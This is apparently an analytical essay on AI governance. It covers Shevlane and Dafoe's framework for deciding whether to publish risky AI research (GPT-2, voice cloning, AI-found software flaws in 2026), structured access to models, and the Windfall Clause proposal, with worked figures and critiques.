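Moderately capable attackers gain the most from published research, because an amateur can't use it and a leading intelligence agency probably has it already. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone" and draw it as a hump on a graph without numbers.

A rough formula gives the same shape. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker could use the knowledge once he had it, and *d* the chance that he would have got it without the publication. Publication then raises his chance of using it by *a*(1 − *d*). With some invented figures:

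| Attacker | Could use it (*a*) | Would have it anyway (*d*) | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| Skilled criminal group | 80% | 20% | 64 points |
| Intelligence agency | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

The band shifts depending on what the researchers publish. If they add working code, the amateur's *a* might rise to 40 percent, and publication adds 40 points for him instead of 5. The agency gains hardly anything from the code, since its engineers could have written it from the paper. The agency gains far more from a brilliant insight. If only a handful of scientists in the world could have had the idea, even the agency's *d* falls to almost nothing, and publication adds close to 100 points. Model weights matter most to people who understand the method but can't pay for the training, so a free copy helps more people when the model costs more to train.

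GPT-2 contained few new ideas because it was mostly a larger version of earlier models. Leahy estimated that OpenAI's published code was about 80 percent of what he needed. Holding back the weights therefore mainly stopped people who had neither $50,000 nor a grant from Google. It would not have been much of an obstacle to a government, but most people who might misuse a model are not governments, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its most capable potential abusers.

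### A software flaw and a faked voice

In 2019 criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in a piece of software, though they don't take either case through every factor. Filling the gaps gives roughly this:

| | Publishing a software flaw | Publishing a method for cloning voices |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because there are always more flaws to find | Some could rebuild it from a paper; few could have invented it |
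| Can attackers use it? | Easily, if someone also publishes attack code | Easily, once there is a tool; they also need a recording and a plausible story |
| Does it tell defenders anything? | Yes, exactly what to fix | Not much, once they know that cloning is possible |
| Who works on a solution? | The maker of the software | Nobody in particular |
| Does a solution exist? | Yes, a patch removes the flaw | Only in part |
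| What does it cost to spread? | Little, with automatic updates | A lot, because people have to stop trusting voices they know |

The last three rows account for most of the difference. Recognising people by their voices is too useful to give up altogether. A telephone company could try to detect fake voices automatically, but it would have to monitor calls and would raise many false alarms. If one call in 1,000 is fake and the detector is right about 95 percent of both real and fake calls, then out of 100,000 calls it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and also flag 4,995 real ones. About 98 percent of its warnings would be wrong, and people would soon ignore them.

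Detectors of fake articles can also help forgers. The Grover team found that when they removed the fake articles their detector could spot, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A forger with a copy of the detector can do the same and publish only the articles it doesn't flag.

The voice case is perhaps less hopeless than it looks in the table. A company can require its staff to call back on a known number before they send money, which costs almost nothing. That would not help a grandmother who gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson and says he is in jail. So the balance between attackers and defenders may depend on the victim as much as on the technology, and firms with procedures can protect themselves long before families can.

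### "Somebody else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would have published the same thing within months. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ignore that possibility when deciding and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Ten laboratories might all discover the same dangerous method and all prefer that nobody publish it. If each expects at least one of the other nine to publish, each will think its own restraint would achieve nothing. All ten then publish, and their expectations prove correct only because the others reasoned the same way.

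OpenAI did not follow the rule. In its May 2019 update, it said one reason for releasing a larger version was that others were likely to copy and publish the model. Gokaslan and colleagues released the full-sized model partly because, they wrote, "our replication efforts are not unique".

A researcher could object that if somebody is certain to publish, following the rule impedes science somewhat and protects no one. A single exception can also undo everyone else's restraint. OpenAI knew of five groups able to copy GPT-2. If each were 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all five would do so is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. With 20 groups, it is only 12 percent.

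But the chance that others will publish can change, as Leahy's case shows. After his announcement he spoke to Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team and told him more about how people might use GPT-2 for disinformation. Leahy found this informative but still meant to publish. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but said it mattered whether AI researchers would learn to let each other take their time before they built something really dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and didn't release his model. This was more or less the argument that Shevlane and Dafoe later made in their paper, and it persuaded him when the argument about direct harm had not.

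It did not work on the Brown students or the Salesforce team, who published without consulting OpenAI's policy staff. Even so, a rule that only some groups follow can give defenders a few months, which is valuable if they can use the time.

The framework's treatment of other people's actions is also puzzling. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to consider that attackers may discover something independently, but not that colleagues may publish it, though both concern what would happen anyway. The best justification is probably that colleagues can adopt a rule and attackers won't. If so, the rule should cover only people it might influence. A laboratory that has never shown any interest in restraint is more like an attacker who will find the method independently, and researchers would be foolish to ignore what it might publish.

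### Are software flaws still easy to patch?

The contrast between AI and software depends on software flaws being easy to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020 that developers can often make a patch within weeks, and that the patch fully removes the flaw and spreads easily. Since then, AI has become very good at finding flaws. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

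In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release. The companies were to use the model to find flaws in their own code before attackers had anything similar. Ed Skoudis, who runs a security testing firm, told IT Brew that this was a chance to "drain the swamp of vulnerabilities" (*Security pros see Anthropic's AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly*, 2026).

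The flaws are being fixed slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes, or about 800 findings for every fix. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reported the same number of fixes. According to VulnCheck, only 7,349 of the findings, about a fifth, were public.

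These figures make the situation look worse than it is because they leave out many repairs and include some findings that don't need one. Mozilla alone patched 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after using Mythos Preview, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. That is more than the figures' total of 217. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

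Still, Mozilla has paid engineers, while a lot of important free software depends on a few volunteers. Some of these volunteers have reportedly asked Anthropic to slow down because they can't keep up. A patch for any one flaw may be as easy to write as it was in 2020, but somebody has to find the time. This comes under resources for finding a solution in the framework. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people a disclosure will set to work, which makes sense when disclosures arrive one at a time, but when thousands arrive together, each one takes attention from the rest.

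Attackers have not used most of the new flaws. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, cites VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year, which show that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. That is 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. But if the share stays the same while the number of flaws doubles, the number that attackers exploit doubles too. At the 1.4 percent that Clubic reports, attackers would exploit about 1,400 out of 100,000 flaws, against fewer than 700 the year before.

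Attacks also come sooner. Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80. About 23 percent of these flaws were attacked on or before the day of publication. At least some attackers already knew about those flaws, while defenders still needed the information.

AI seems to be moving the middle band downwards as well. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in an add-on for the website software WordPress. It took him six hours, and more than 40,000 sites used the add-on. In the formula above, AI raises the amateur's *a*, because it can help him use what others have published, and also his *d*, because he can now find flaws himself. Keeping any particular flaw secret is therefore less useful than it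 was, which on its own is a reason to publish, but the shortage of people to write patches is a reason to wait. The better choice depends on the program, and for one with a single tired maintainer it is probably to wait.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a calmer view. According to CyberScoop, it reported in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI tools had risen markedly since September, but that these were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar attacks, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. So solutions mostly exist, and the trouble is getting people to adopt them. This supports Shevlane and Dafoe's point that human behaviour is often the weakest link even in computer security. It also weakens their contrast between software and the social systems they said were hard to patch, because software in 2026 looks more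 like those systems.

A model that finds software flaws also blurs the line between the two fields, because publishing the model differs from publishing a flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw can warn the software's maker before publishing it, but releasing the weights of a capable hacking model gives every user the means to find thousands of flaws in programs whose makers have had no warning.

### Lending a model instead of publishing it

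Shevlane later came to think that the debate over what to publish had asked too narrow a question. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that technical knowledge has no "sweet spot" at which a person knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. When Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might produce offensive replies, they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it for anything. Published information is also easy to pass on and impossible to take back.

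A model is a tool as well as information, though, and people can use a tool without owning it. Under structured access the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people send requests over the internet. Two kinds of control make this work:

- Controls on use. The developer can build limits into the model, decide who may have an account, watch for abuse and cut people off.
- Controls on modification and copying. These stop users from removing the limits or building a version without them.

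Shevlane gives GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, because OpenAI offered it only through an online service with rules about what customers could build. Its predecessor, GPT-2, doesn't count, since anyone who downloaded it could change it. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were also worse at everything, including harmless uses.

One objection is that controlling access gives a few companies a lot of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that giving everyone a technology does not make everyone equally powerful. If anyone can download software for monitoring workers, bosses will use it on employees, who will not be able to use it on their bosses. This is a good point about open release, but it doesn't show that companies will choose their customers well. His suggestion that outside bodies set the terms is a better answer, but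 it depends on somebody setting one up.

Developers in 2026 have tried both approaches with models that can hack. In October the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone has been able to download since early November. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, The Next Web reported, so the filtering removed only a small part of the gain.

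Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot left out, and the company can't recall the model. Moonshot says that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a reasonable argument about defenders' resources, though those organisations would still have to fix what they found.

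Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It is therefore judging releases by what other developers have already built, the kind of reasoning that Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to give up. The policy slows the spread of hacking ability but sets no limit on it. If every developer of open models adopted it, none of them would push the frontier forward, but they could all release weights up to the new level each time a company with a closed model did.

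Anthropic chose restricted access. According to its November 2026 announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Shevlane described a similar arrangement in 2022, with limits built into the product for most people and checks on identity and purpose for the rest. Unlike Moonshot, Anthropic can also tighten the terms later.

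Restricted access has weak points too. The British agency found attackers using cheap open models, but also illicitly resold access to other models. A company that finds thousands of flaws also has to store the list securely. Nick Reese of New York University told IT Brew that his first reaction to Glasswing was, "Wow, that's a big target". A spy service that stole the list would have a ready supply of unpatched flaws.

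Restricting access seems safer when a model is well ahead of everything people can download. The main benefit is that defenders get a head start, so its value depends on how much they manage to fix before open models catch up. If a program's maintainer has a thousand unread reports, keeping Mythos restricted for another year would do little for that program, and paying the maintainer might do more.

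### What the framework leaves out

Because Shevlane and Dafoe set structural risks aside and count only deliberate harm, their examples mostly involve crime and abuse. Their appendix on accidents includes the example of a student who releases what he thinks is a harmless computer worm, which then spreads far more aggressively than he expected. Much of the framework still applies to him because, like an attacker, he needs to be able to use the research and might have managed without it. The remedy is different because the developer can often fix the technology before publishing it.

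The framework also omits the benefits of openness outside security. Publication speeds up science and economic growth, lets scientists in different countries work together, and gives outsiders some idea of what laboratories are doing. A reader who took the framework as a complete test would therefore withhold too much research. Shevlane and Dafoe say that their analysis should be only one input into a decision about publishing, and that these other benefits might outweigh a loss of security.

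The paper also gives no way to combine the factors. Zellers could have accepted every factor on its list and still released Grover, because he believed his detector was a good enough defence for the time being. OpenAI thought a similar detector was not good enough. They disagreed about how accurate a detector has to be, and settling that requires measuring how many fakes get through and how they affect readers.

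## The Windfall Clause: a pledge to give away extreme profits

O'Keefe and colleagues asked what should happen if a company earned enormous profits from AI models it kept on its own computers. They took up an idea that Bostrom had suggested in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI firms would sign a binding contract now, while such profits still look remote, to donate a share of them if they ever earn them. Lawyers call this an ex ante commitment, because the firm makes it before anyone knows who will have to pay.

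The AIES paper summarises a much longer report that FHI published in 2020. In the report, O'Keefe and colleagues examine company law, historical precedents and fifteen objections and alternatives. They think the Clause is promising enough to study further but are "not very confident" that firms should adopt it.

### Four motives, and a fifth for another audience

The AIES paper gives four reasons for such a pledge:

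- Jobs. If AI could do almost all work better and more cheaply than people, many people might become unemployable through no fault of their own. Clause money could pay for retraining, or for useful activities that no market pays for, such as community service.
- Inequality. Automation tends to move income from workers to the owners of capital, who are already few and rich.
- Stability. People who share in the gains have less reason to support drastic political reactions to a new economy.
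- Norms. Many companies have published ethical principles for AI. Signing a contract that could cost billions is a more convincing sign that a company means them.

O'Keefe gave another reason when he announced the report on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the post, *FHI Report*, he acknowledged that most of the movement's work on AI had dealt with extinction. But he argued that a future in which advanced AI arrives safely but benefits only a few people would still be far worse than it could be. For example, developers might build an AI mainly to serve one company's shareholders, and the arrangement might become permanent. The AIES paper does not include this long-termist argument.

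### What a firm would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the payment formula to meet six criteria:

- Transparency. Anyone should be able to check easily whether a firm has paid what it owes.
- Elasticity. The amount should depend on the size of the world economy, because a profit that is astonishing today may be ordinary in 2060.
- Adequacy. The payments should be large enough for the problems they are meant to address.
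- A small early commitment. Firms should start paying a little before they reach windfall profits. This tests the system and makes it harder for a firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound.
- Incentive alignment. A firm should always be better off if it earns more.
- Competitiveness. Firms that sign should still be able to compete with firms that don't.

The formula works like an income tax, with brackets set as shares of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A firm owes nothing on yearly pre-tax profits up to 0.1 percent of GWP, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of GWP, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that.

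In the paper's example, a firm makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product (GWP) is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The GWP figure comes from an OECD forecast, and the profit is simply a round number.

| Part of the profit | Size | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $268 billion (0.1% of GWP) | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| $268 billion to $2.68 trillion (1% of GWP) | $2.412 trillion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
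| $2.68 trillion to $5 trillion | $2.32 trillion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5 trillion | 9.8% on average | $488.12 billion |

Under the formula, a firm always has an incentive to earn more. The rate jumps from 1 to 20 percent when profits pass 1 percent of GWP, but the higher rate applies only to profits above that threshold. The firm's total payment is 0.9 percent of its profits at the threshold, about 10 percent when profits reach 2 percent of GWP, and 18 percent when they reach 10 percent.

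It is more doubtful whether the Clause would provide enough money. The world will probably have about 10 billion people in 2060, so $488 billion comes to about $49 per person per year. The paper describes the Clause as a kind of "unemployability insurance", but $49 a year can't support someone who has permanently lost their job. The firm's owners would keep 90 percent of the profit before tax, which also limits how much the Clause can reduce inequality.

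The same money would do far more good if it went to fewer people. The poorest billion could receive $488 each, and health programmes against malaria or parasitic worms might do even more good per dollar. The full report outlines three ways to distribute the money: a fund run by experts who look for the most effective projects, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund that uses AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. O'Keefe and colleagues don't choose among them. The trust is the easiest to defend as fair, but it would give each person very little unless profits were several times larger than in the example.

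### Does the first threshold still mark a windfall?

When the report was written, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was making profits of more than 0.1 percent of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company, made about 0.06 percent in 2018.

In 2024 GWP was about $111 trillion, which puts the first threshold at $111 billion. Apple reported pre-tax profits of about $123 billion for its 2024 financial year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $120 billion, so both would have owed money. Apple would have owed 1 percent of the $12 billion above the threshold, or about $120 million. Aramco, with pre-tax profits of roughly $200 billion, would have owed about $900 million.

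So the first threshold no longer marks extraordinary profits, and a company can cross it by selling phones or oil. This is not a serious problem for the proposal, since the lowest paying bracket was meant only as practice. The second threshold, at 1 percent of GWP, still marks a windfall. In 2024 it would have been $1.1 trillion, more than five times what Aramco made.

A bigger problem is that a company can make its owners very rich without making a profit. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic had sales of $16 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year. Under the Clause, it would owe nothing, possibly for years, even while its shareholders sold their shares for huge sums.

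O'Keefe and colleagues considered using a company's market value instead of its profits. They thought this "especially promising", since managers can't easily push the share price down without angering shareholders. But a firm might have to pay in a year when it had made no money. It could pay in shares, another variant they considered.

### What the promise costs today

The case for signing early depends on the pledge being cheap to make. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060 and that, if it does, it will owe $488.12 billion a year forever. They discount future payments by 10 percent a year, since a future dollar is worth less to a company than a dollar now.

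The Clause would have an estimated present cost of $64.9 billion if the windfall were certain, and $649 million if it had a 1 percent chance of happening. The paper compares the smaller figure with the $414 million, in 2010 dollars, that the drug company Gilead Sciences gave away in 2015, when it was the largest corporate donor. The smaller figure is about 60 percent higher than Gilead's donations.

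The $64.9 billion is too low. A discount rate of 10 percent normally means dividing by 1.1 for each year of waiting. The formula printed in the full report multiplies by 0.9 instead. Over one year this hardly matters, because $100 due next year is worth $90.91 by the usual method and $90 by theirs. Over 41 years the gap becomes large. In billions of dollars, the two sums are:

- Multiplying by 0.9 each year: 488.12 × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 = 64.9
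- Dividing by 1.1 each year: 488.12 × 11 ÷ 1.1⁴¹ = 107.9

If the payments start a year later, the correct figure is $98 billion. At a 1 percent chance, the promise therefore costs about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's donations.

The comparison with Gilead has another flaw, which works in the opposite direction. Gilead's $414 million was one year's giving, while the cost of the Clause covers all the payments it would ever require. Giving $414 million every year forever would have a present cost of more than $4 billion. The conclusion that a large company could have afforded to sign in 2019 therefore still holds despite the mistake.

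It may not hold in 2026. If a leading AI company now thinks it has a 10 percent chance of reaching the same profits by 2040, the expected cost of signing, with the same yearly payments, is about $141 billion. In the full report, O'Keefe and colleagues warned that "the clock is ticking" because a firm has much more to lose by signing once it has a clear prospect of a windfall.

*The Windfall Clause* lists three benefits to the firm to weigh against the cost: goodwill, easier recruitment and less political risk. It cites a study which found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. If even a small part of that difference applied to highly paid AI researchers, the savings might cover the cost of a pledge made early enough.

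The paper's best historical example of political risk is Union Minière, a company that made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits. The precedent is slightly awkward because the people of the Congo got nothing from the offer.

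### Why company law might allow it

The directors of an American company have to act in its interests, and giving away hundreds of billions of dollars doesn't obviously serve them. The full report concentrates on Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Courts there usually defer to managers' judgement and allow charitable gifts of a reasonable size. They have used the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which is 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. The $488 billion in the example falls just inside that limit, but a larger windfall would exceed it.

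O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signs. They compare the promise to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005 Facebook granted options to Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive. He used them in 2012 and 2013 to buy 120 million shares at six cents each, for a pre-tax gain of over $5.3 billion. That sum would have been absurd pay at a company worth about $100 million earlier in 2005, but nobody knew when Facebook granted the options that they would be worth so much.

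Like stock options, the Clause becomes expensive only if the shareholders have done extremely well. But options reward someone for building the business, while the Clause mostly earns the company goodwill. Judges who defer to managers might accept goodwill as a return, but they have never had to consider a gift on this scale.

A shareholder challenging the Clause would probably have to sue within about three years of its signing. Delaware courts don't treat each payment under an old contract as a new wrong, so a shareholder who waited until the windfall arrived would most likely be too late. O'Keefe and colleagues also looked briefly at China, where company law tells firms to "bear social responsibilities", though this provision is not enforceable.

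The legal argument allows a firm to sign because it is unlikely to earn a windfall, so the firms most likely to earn one have the weakest legal case for signing. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that, if a firm's managers are obeying the law, signing is evidence that the firm is less likely to earn extreme profits. The problem is less severe for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now public benefit corporations and so must pursue a social good as well as profit.

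### "Windfall profits should just be taxed"

The AIES paper answers two objections. The simpler one is that elected governments should tax windfall profits and decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxation might be better overall, but they defend the Clause because it requires persuading a few firms instead of a political majority, and because it can send money abroad. If an American company earned the windfall, American taxes would mostly benefit Americans, while people in Kenya or Peru could lose their jobs to the same technology and get nothing.

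The contract could reduce a firm's payment under the Clause if the combined burden of tax and Clause became too heavy. The full report suggests that an independent body could decide when a tax is good enough to replace the Clause, accepting a fair global tax but not a badly designed national one.

On the forum where O'Keefe announced the report, a former equity analyst objected that the Clause, like a tax on profits, would discourage investment and make everyone poorer in the long run. In the commenter's example, a project that returns 20 percent before tax would return only 5 percent after a 25 percent corporate tax and a 50 percent Clause payment, which is too little for most companies to invest.

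The example is rather extreme, because the 50 percent rate starts only when a single firm's profits exceed a tenth of everything the world produces. At the 20 percent rate the project would return 11 percent, compared with 15 percent after tax alone, which is still a real disincentive. O'Keefe conceded in his reply that the Clause would discourage innovation to some extent, but thought its benefits probably outweighed this. He compared it to a fuel tax that pays for road repairs, because profit is an imperfect measure of the harm AI does but roughly proportional to it, as fuel use is to road damage.

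He also said that the Clause can't legally stop a government from taxing a firm but will probably make new taxes less likely. This gives firms a reason to sign, but it ought to worry everyone else, because a government that would otherwise have raised taxes on a windfall by 30 percent might settle for a donation of 10 percent.

### Holding the winner to its word

The other objection in the paper is that firms will get out of paying. O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways to do it, and have a reasonable answer to each:

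- Moving profits to a subsidiary or sister company. The contract can add up the profits of the whole group, wherever it earns them.
- Paying the money out as dividends first. This would be illegal, since a company has to allow for its debts before it pays dividends, as long as the Clause is legally binding.
- Selling the technology to a firm that hasn't signed. The price would count as profit, so the Clause would take its share of that.

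A firm could also exploit the brackets by splitting up. Suppose the firm with $5 trillion in profits becomes five independent companies with the same shareholders, each making $1 trillion. None of them reaches 1 percent of GWP, so each owes 1 percent of $732 billion, and together they owe $36.6 billion instead of $488 billion. The contract could prevent this by adding together the profits of any successor companies, but that term would have to be included from the start, and there are surely other loopholes nobody has thought of yet.

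Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, thought this was the central difficulty. In a 2020 critique, which O'Keefe later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, Leike imagines a firm with $11 trillion in yearly profits. The firm could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the Clause for a single year. The people drafting the contract today might have $10 million, which he calls a very high budget, so they would face an opponent with a million times their resources.

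Leike looked for precedents and found nothing close. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars suing two people over a leaflet. The two defendants spent about £30,000 and lost, so even in that case the ratio of spending was below a thousand to one.

Leike's numbers fit a clause that takes everything above $1 trillion. At the rates O'Keefe and colleagues propose, and with GWP at its 2024 level, the firm would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have a fifth as much reason to fight. The beneficiaries' budget could also be larger than $10 million. Anyone with a good legal claim to $2 trillion could find investors to fund the lawsuit, and the contract could make the firm pay both sides' costs. A commenter on Leike's critique argued that legal spending has diminishing returns, since after a certain point the result depends on the evidence and the judge.

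These replies help in court, but a firm that earns a tenth of world output might not have to win there. It could lobby for a new law or threaten to move to another country. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention bribery and intimidation, and admit that the Clause can't guarantee the rule of law. O'Keefe says Leike's critique partly inspired his later thinking on law-following AI.

A firm could also break the contract before there is any windfall to share. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post on English law, questions whether a court could then award adequate damages. The court would have to value a small chance of an enormous payment. By the corrected figures above, the promise is worth $1.08 billion if the chance is 1 percent and $10.8 billion if it is 10 percent, and experts on AI disagree about the chance by at least that much. The contract could name a panel of experts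 to decide, but the post warns that the award might then depend heavily on who was on the panel, and that the firm would want sceptics.

### When would firms sign?

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Clause to share wealth. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether it could also make AI safer, and whether firms would gain by joining. They added it to the mathematical race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which works like this:

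- Each firm has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing.
- Winning safely is worth 1 to a firm. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

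Under the Clause, the winner donates a share *τ* of the prize. A firm values each dollar it donates at 1 − *d* times a dollar it keeps. If *d* is 0.4, donating a dollar is worth as much to the firm as keeping 60 cents.

The Clause makes the race safer by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. If the winner gives everything away, all the firms end up with 1 − *d* whoever wins, and nobody has a reason to cut corners. For smaller pledges the firms behave as if their enmity had fallen to

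*e*(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*).

When all the firms know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by this number, or full safety if its lead is large enough. The main example has two firms, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5. Working it through for *d* = 0.4 gives:

| Share of the prize the winner donates | Risk of disaster | Expected value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
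| Nothing | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 22% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.58 |
| Everything | 0% | 0.60 |

The last row shows, surprisingly, that a firm can be better off promising to give away the entire prize, because the prize is then certain to survive. In this example, the firm gains from this promise whenever *d* is below 0.42.

Firms also have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the risk of disaster without a Clause rises to 45 percent, and a pledge to give everything away is worth making for any *d* up to 0.67. Some firms would then join even though they would rather see a rival win than see the money go to the Clause's causes.

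Bova and colleagues also considered a late Clause, which the firms negotiate once they know who is ahead, so the pledge can be smaller. If the leader would otherwise run a 40 percent risk of disaster, with *d* still at 0.4, a pledge of 53 percent of the prize is just enough to make full safety its best choice, and its expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.79. A leader that is already far enough ahead to be fully safe gains nothing and would rather not join. In other cases, the model suggests that firms that signed early would usually not want to drop the Clause when they learned more, though the leader might want to renegotiate.

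The table is less encouraging for the original proposal, under which the firm in the $5 trillion example would give away about 10 percent of its profits. In the model, a pledge of that size reduces the risk of disaster by only about one percentage point. Making the race safe would take a far larger pledge than O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind.

Much also depends on *d*. A pension fund that owns shares in an AI company probably doesn't think a dollar given to strangers is worth 60 cents to its pensioners. For such investors, *d* is close to 1, and giving everything away is nearly as bad as a disaster. The company's founders might feel differently, particularly if they already planned to give away most of their money.

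The model makes several other strong assumptions, including that there is one winner, that a disaster hurts every firm equally, and that no firm can reach the windfall without taking the risk. It also assumes that the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, although O'Keefe had told a commenter who suggested a similar conditional agreement that it might break competition law. Finally, it assumes that the winner pays. But once the winner has built its AI safely, the danger that made the pledge worthwhile has passed, and it has every reason to look for Leike's loopholes. Bova and colleagues recognise this, but argue that firms have a powerful incentive to find a way to make the Clause credible because they have so much to gain from it.

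### What AI companies have promised instead

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say their mission is to benefit humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made promises about money, though none of these is a Windfall Clause.

OpenAI's profit cap came before the Windfall Clause. OpenAI started as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up a company to raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this as a precedent. Like the Clause, the cap was a binding promise about extreme success, made when such success seemed a long way off. But it depended on each investor's return rather than the size of the world economy, so it could take effect long before profits reached 1 percent of gross world product.

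The cap lasted six years, until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation with no cap. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got a stake worth $130 billion and kept control over the company's board. The stake was about 26 percent of the company.

Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to keep things simple, that investors had put in $10 billion, all of it with the 100-fold cap, so that they could take out $1 trillion at most:

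| Total the company pays out | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI becomes one of the most successful companies in history, but much worse if OpenAI's success goes far beyond that, which is the case the cap and the Clause were both meant for. OpenAI also promised the foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up some of the difference.

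OpenAI got rid of the cap without using a loophole, saying that it had to change its structure to raise enough capital. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, made the same case and added that the non-profit's resources would grow along with the company. O'Keefe and colleagues had called it a valid concern that investors would prefer firms without such obligations, and the end of the cap suggests they were right to take it seriously.

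The company did have to negotiate with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who won commitments on safety and on the non-profit's control. The main threat to a Windfall Clause may therefore be an open renegotiation, held when the firm can plausibly say that it will fall behind without one. Leike's army of lawyers might never be needed, and the public would depend on someone in the negotiations having the power to refuse.

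At Anthropic, the most valuable promise is a personal one by the seven co-founders. Fortune (2026) reported in June that they had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and in October described the pledge as covering 80 percent of their equity. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each would own about 3.2 percent of the main class of shares after the company's planned stock market listing. Eighty percent of their combined holdings would be about 18 percent of the class, or $180 billion if the class is worth $1 trillion.

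Unlike the Clause, this has no threshold, so charities could receive money even if Anthropic never makes a profit. It also covers only the founders, not the other shareholders. If charities kept the shares and Anthropic paid out $5 trillion in a year, the charities would get about $900 billion, more than the Clause would bring in. If they sold the shares soon after the listing, they would miss the windfall. New share issues would also shrink their portion.

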